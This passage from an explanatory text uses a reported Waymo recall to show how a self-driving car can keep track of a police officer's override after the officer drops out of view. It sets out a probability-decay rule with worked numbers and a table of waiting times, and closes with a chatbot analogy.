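A car that correctly decides to obey an officer must also keep obeying for long enough. Waymo recalled its fleet over this problem in November 2026. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

NHTSA published Waymo's recall notice on 24 November. According to a Chinese news report, 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car that has stopped for an officer's hand signal may start moving again, enter the junction without permission and cause a crash.

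The two accounts together suggest that the car stopped obeying the officer's signal too soon. It had recognised the signal and put it ahead of whatever would otherwise have made it drive on, so a sharper camera or a higher priority for officers' signals would probably not have prevented the collision. The cars in the earlier school-bus recall also stopped and then drove on too soon, but their software had prioritised making way for the bus. Neither Claims Journal nor 界面 reports how long the officer was out of sight or what colour the light was, so it isn't clear whether the car went back to following the light or moved for some other reason.

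The recall covers cars with software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, so installing the fix seems to have taken about seven weeks.

### Remembering an officer who is out of sight

If a system reacts only to what it can currently see, it treats an officer hidden behind a lorry as one who has left. When the view of the example junction is clear and the detector reports nobody, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that an officer is there. If a lorry is in the way, however, the detector would report nobody whether or not the officer was still there, so its report is not evidence either way.

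A simple memory rule avoids this mistake. Let π be the probability that the override is in force, as in the mixture formula, and let h be the chance that it ends in any one second. For each second without a view of the officer,

new π = (1 − h) × old π.

Suppose an officer steps into the junction to hold traffic for a fire engine and leaves once it has passed. If such overrides last 30 seconds on average, h is 1/30. Suppose also that the car is 98% sure of the override when a lorry blocks its view. Five seconds later, π is

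0.98 × (29/30)⁵ = 0.83.

With the losses used above, driving on now has an expected loss of 83, compared with 0.17 for waiting, but a car without memory drives on anyway.

When the view clears, the car can use what it sees:

updated π = π × a / [π × a + (1 − π) × b].

Here a is the chance of detecting no officer if the override is still in force, and b is the chance of detecting no officer if it has ended. While the lorry blocks the view, both are 1 and π does not change. With a clear view and the detector described earlier, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. If the lorry moves after five seconds and the car detects no officer, π falls from 0.83 to about 0.05. That is still above the 1% threshold, so the car should check again before it moves. If a second check with independent errors also detected no officer, π would fall to about 0.0005 and the car could go.

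The value of a depends on the situation. An officer who has lowered both arms but is still in charge is harder to recognise, so a might be 0.3 instead of 0.01. The first clear look then reduces π only from 0.83 to 0.59, so the car needs more evidence before it can treat the override as over.

Memory also helps with overrides that are visible only over time. In the traffic breaks that Hogan describes, a patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes. Hogan has seen one officer control six lanes this way. At any moment, most of the lanes look open, and a car that plans only from the current view will find a gap to drive through. To recognize the override, a system must remember where the patrol car was a few seconds earlier and predict that it will come back.

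### Holding on for too long

Memory can also keep a car waiting after the override has ended. How long it waits depends heavily on h. The table shows π for overrides that last 30 seconds or 10 minutes on average, when the officer stays out of sight and no other evidence arrives.

| Time since the officer was last in view | Average override of 30 seconds | Average override of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
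| 5 seconds | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 30 seconds | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 2 minutes | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Time until π is below 1% | 2 minutes 16 seconds | 46 minutes |

An officer at a collision might stay in charge for ten minutes on average. If a car uses the 30-second average there, it drives on after 2 minutes 16 seconds, when there is still a 78% chance that the officer is in charge. If it uses the ten-minute average for the officer with the fire engine, it may wait at a green light for 45 minutes after the officer has gone.

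A wait that long has been reported. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who sat behind two Waymo cars at a junction for 50 minutes before calling the police. Late release may not have been the cause, since a car can get stuck at a green light for many reasons, but the effect on the people behind is the same.

The long wait comes partly from two assumptions in the rule. The first is that the override is equally likely to end in any given second, but an officer holding traffic for a fire engine is much more likely to leave just after the engine passes. The second is that a needless stop does the same harm however long it lasts. The harm grows with every minute, so the threshold should rise as the wait gets longer. But a car that simply becomes less cautious with time is more likely to drive into a junction that the officer still controls.

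It is better to look for other evidence. Suppose that cars in the next lane set off in 90% of cases where the officer has left and in 5% of cases where the officer is still holding traffic. Seeing them go divides the odds that the override is still in force by 18. With the ten-minute average, this would reduce π after one minute from 89% to about 30%, and two more equally strong, independent signs would bring it below 1%. The car could move forward slightly to see round the lorry, or check whether the patrol car is still there. Other drivers are not fully reliable evidence, though. In Austin in January 2026, five of them passed the same school bus that the Waymo car passed.

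The evidence that an override has ended also depends on the type of override. When an officer directing traffic leaves a junction, the light usually applies again, but a driver who has been pulled over normally has to stay until the officer gives permission to leave, even if the officer walks away. *When Stopping Fails* lists a 2022 case in which San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car for driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. A system that assumes every override ends when the officer is no longer nearby will usually be right at junctions but wrong at roadside stops.

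An override with a stated limit is easier to end correctly. The shop manager's discount ends once the chatbot applies it to the late order, and the chatbot can record that limit when it receives the permission. If the manager writes "be generous with customers today", the chatbot needs the date, the shop's closing time, and a rule for whether a conversation that began before closing still counts.
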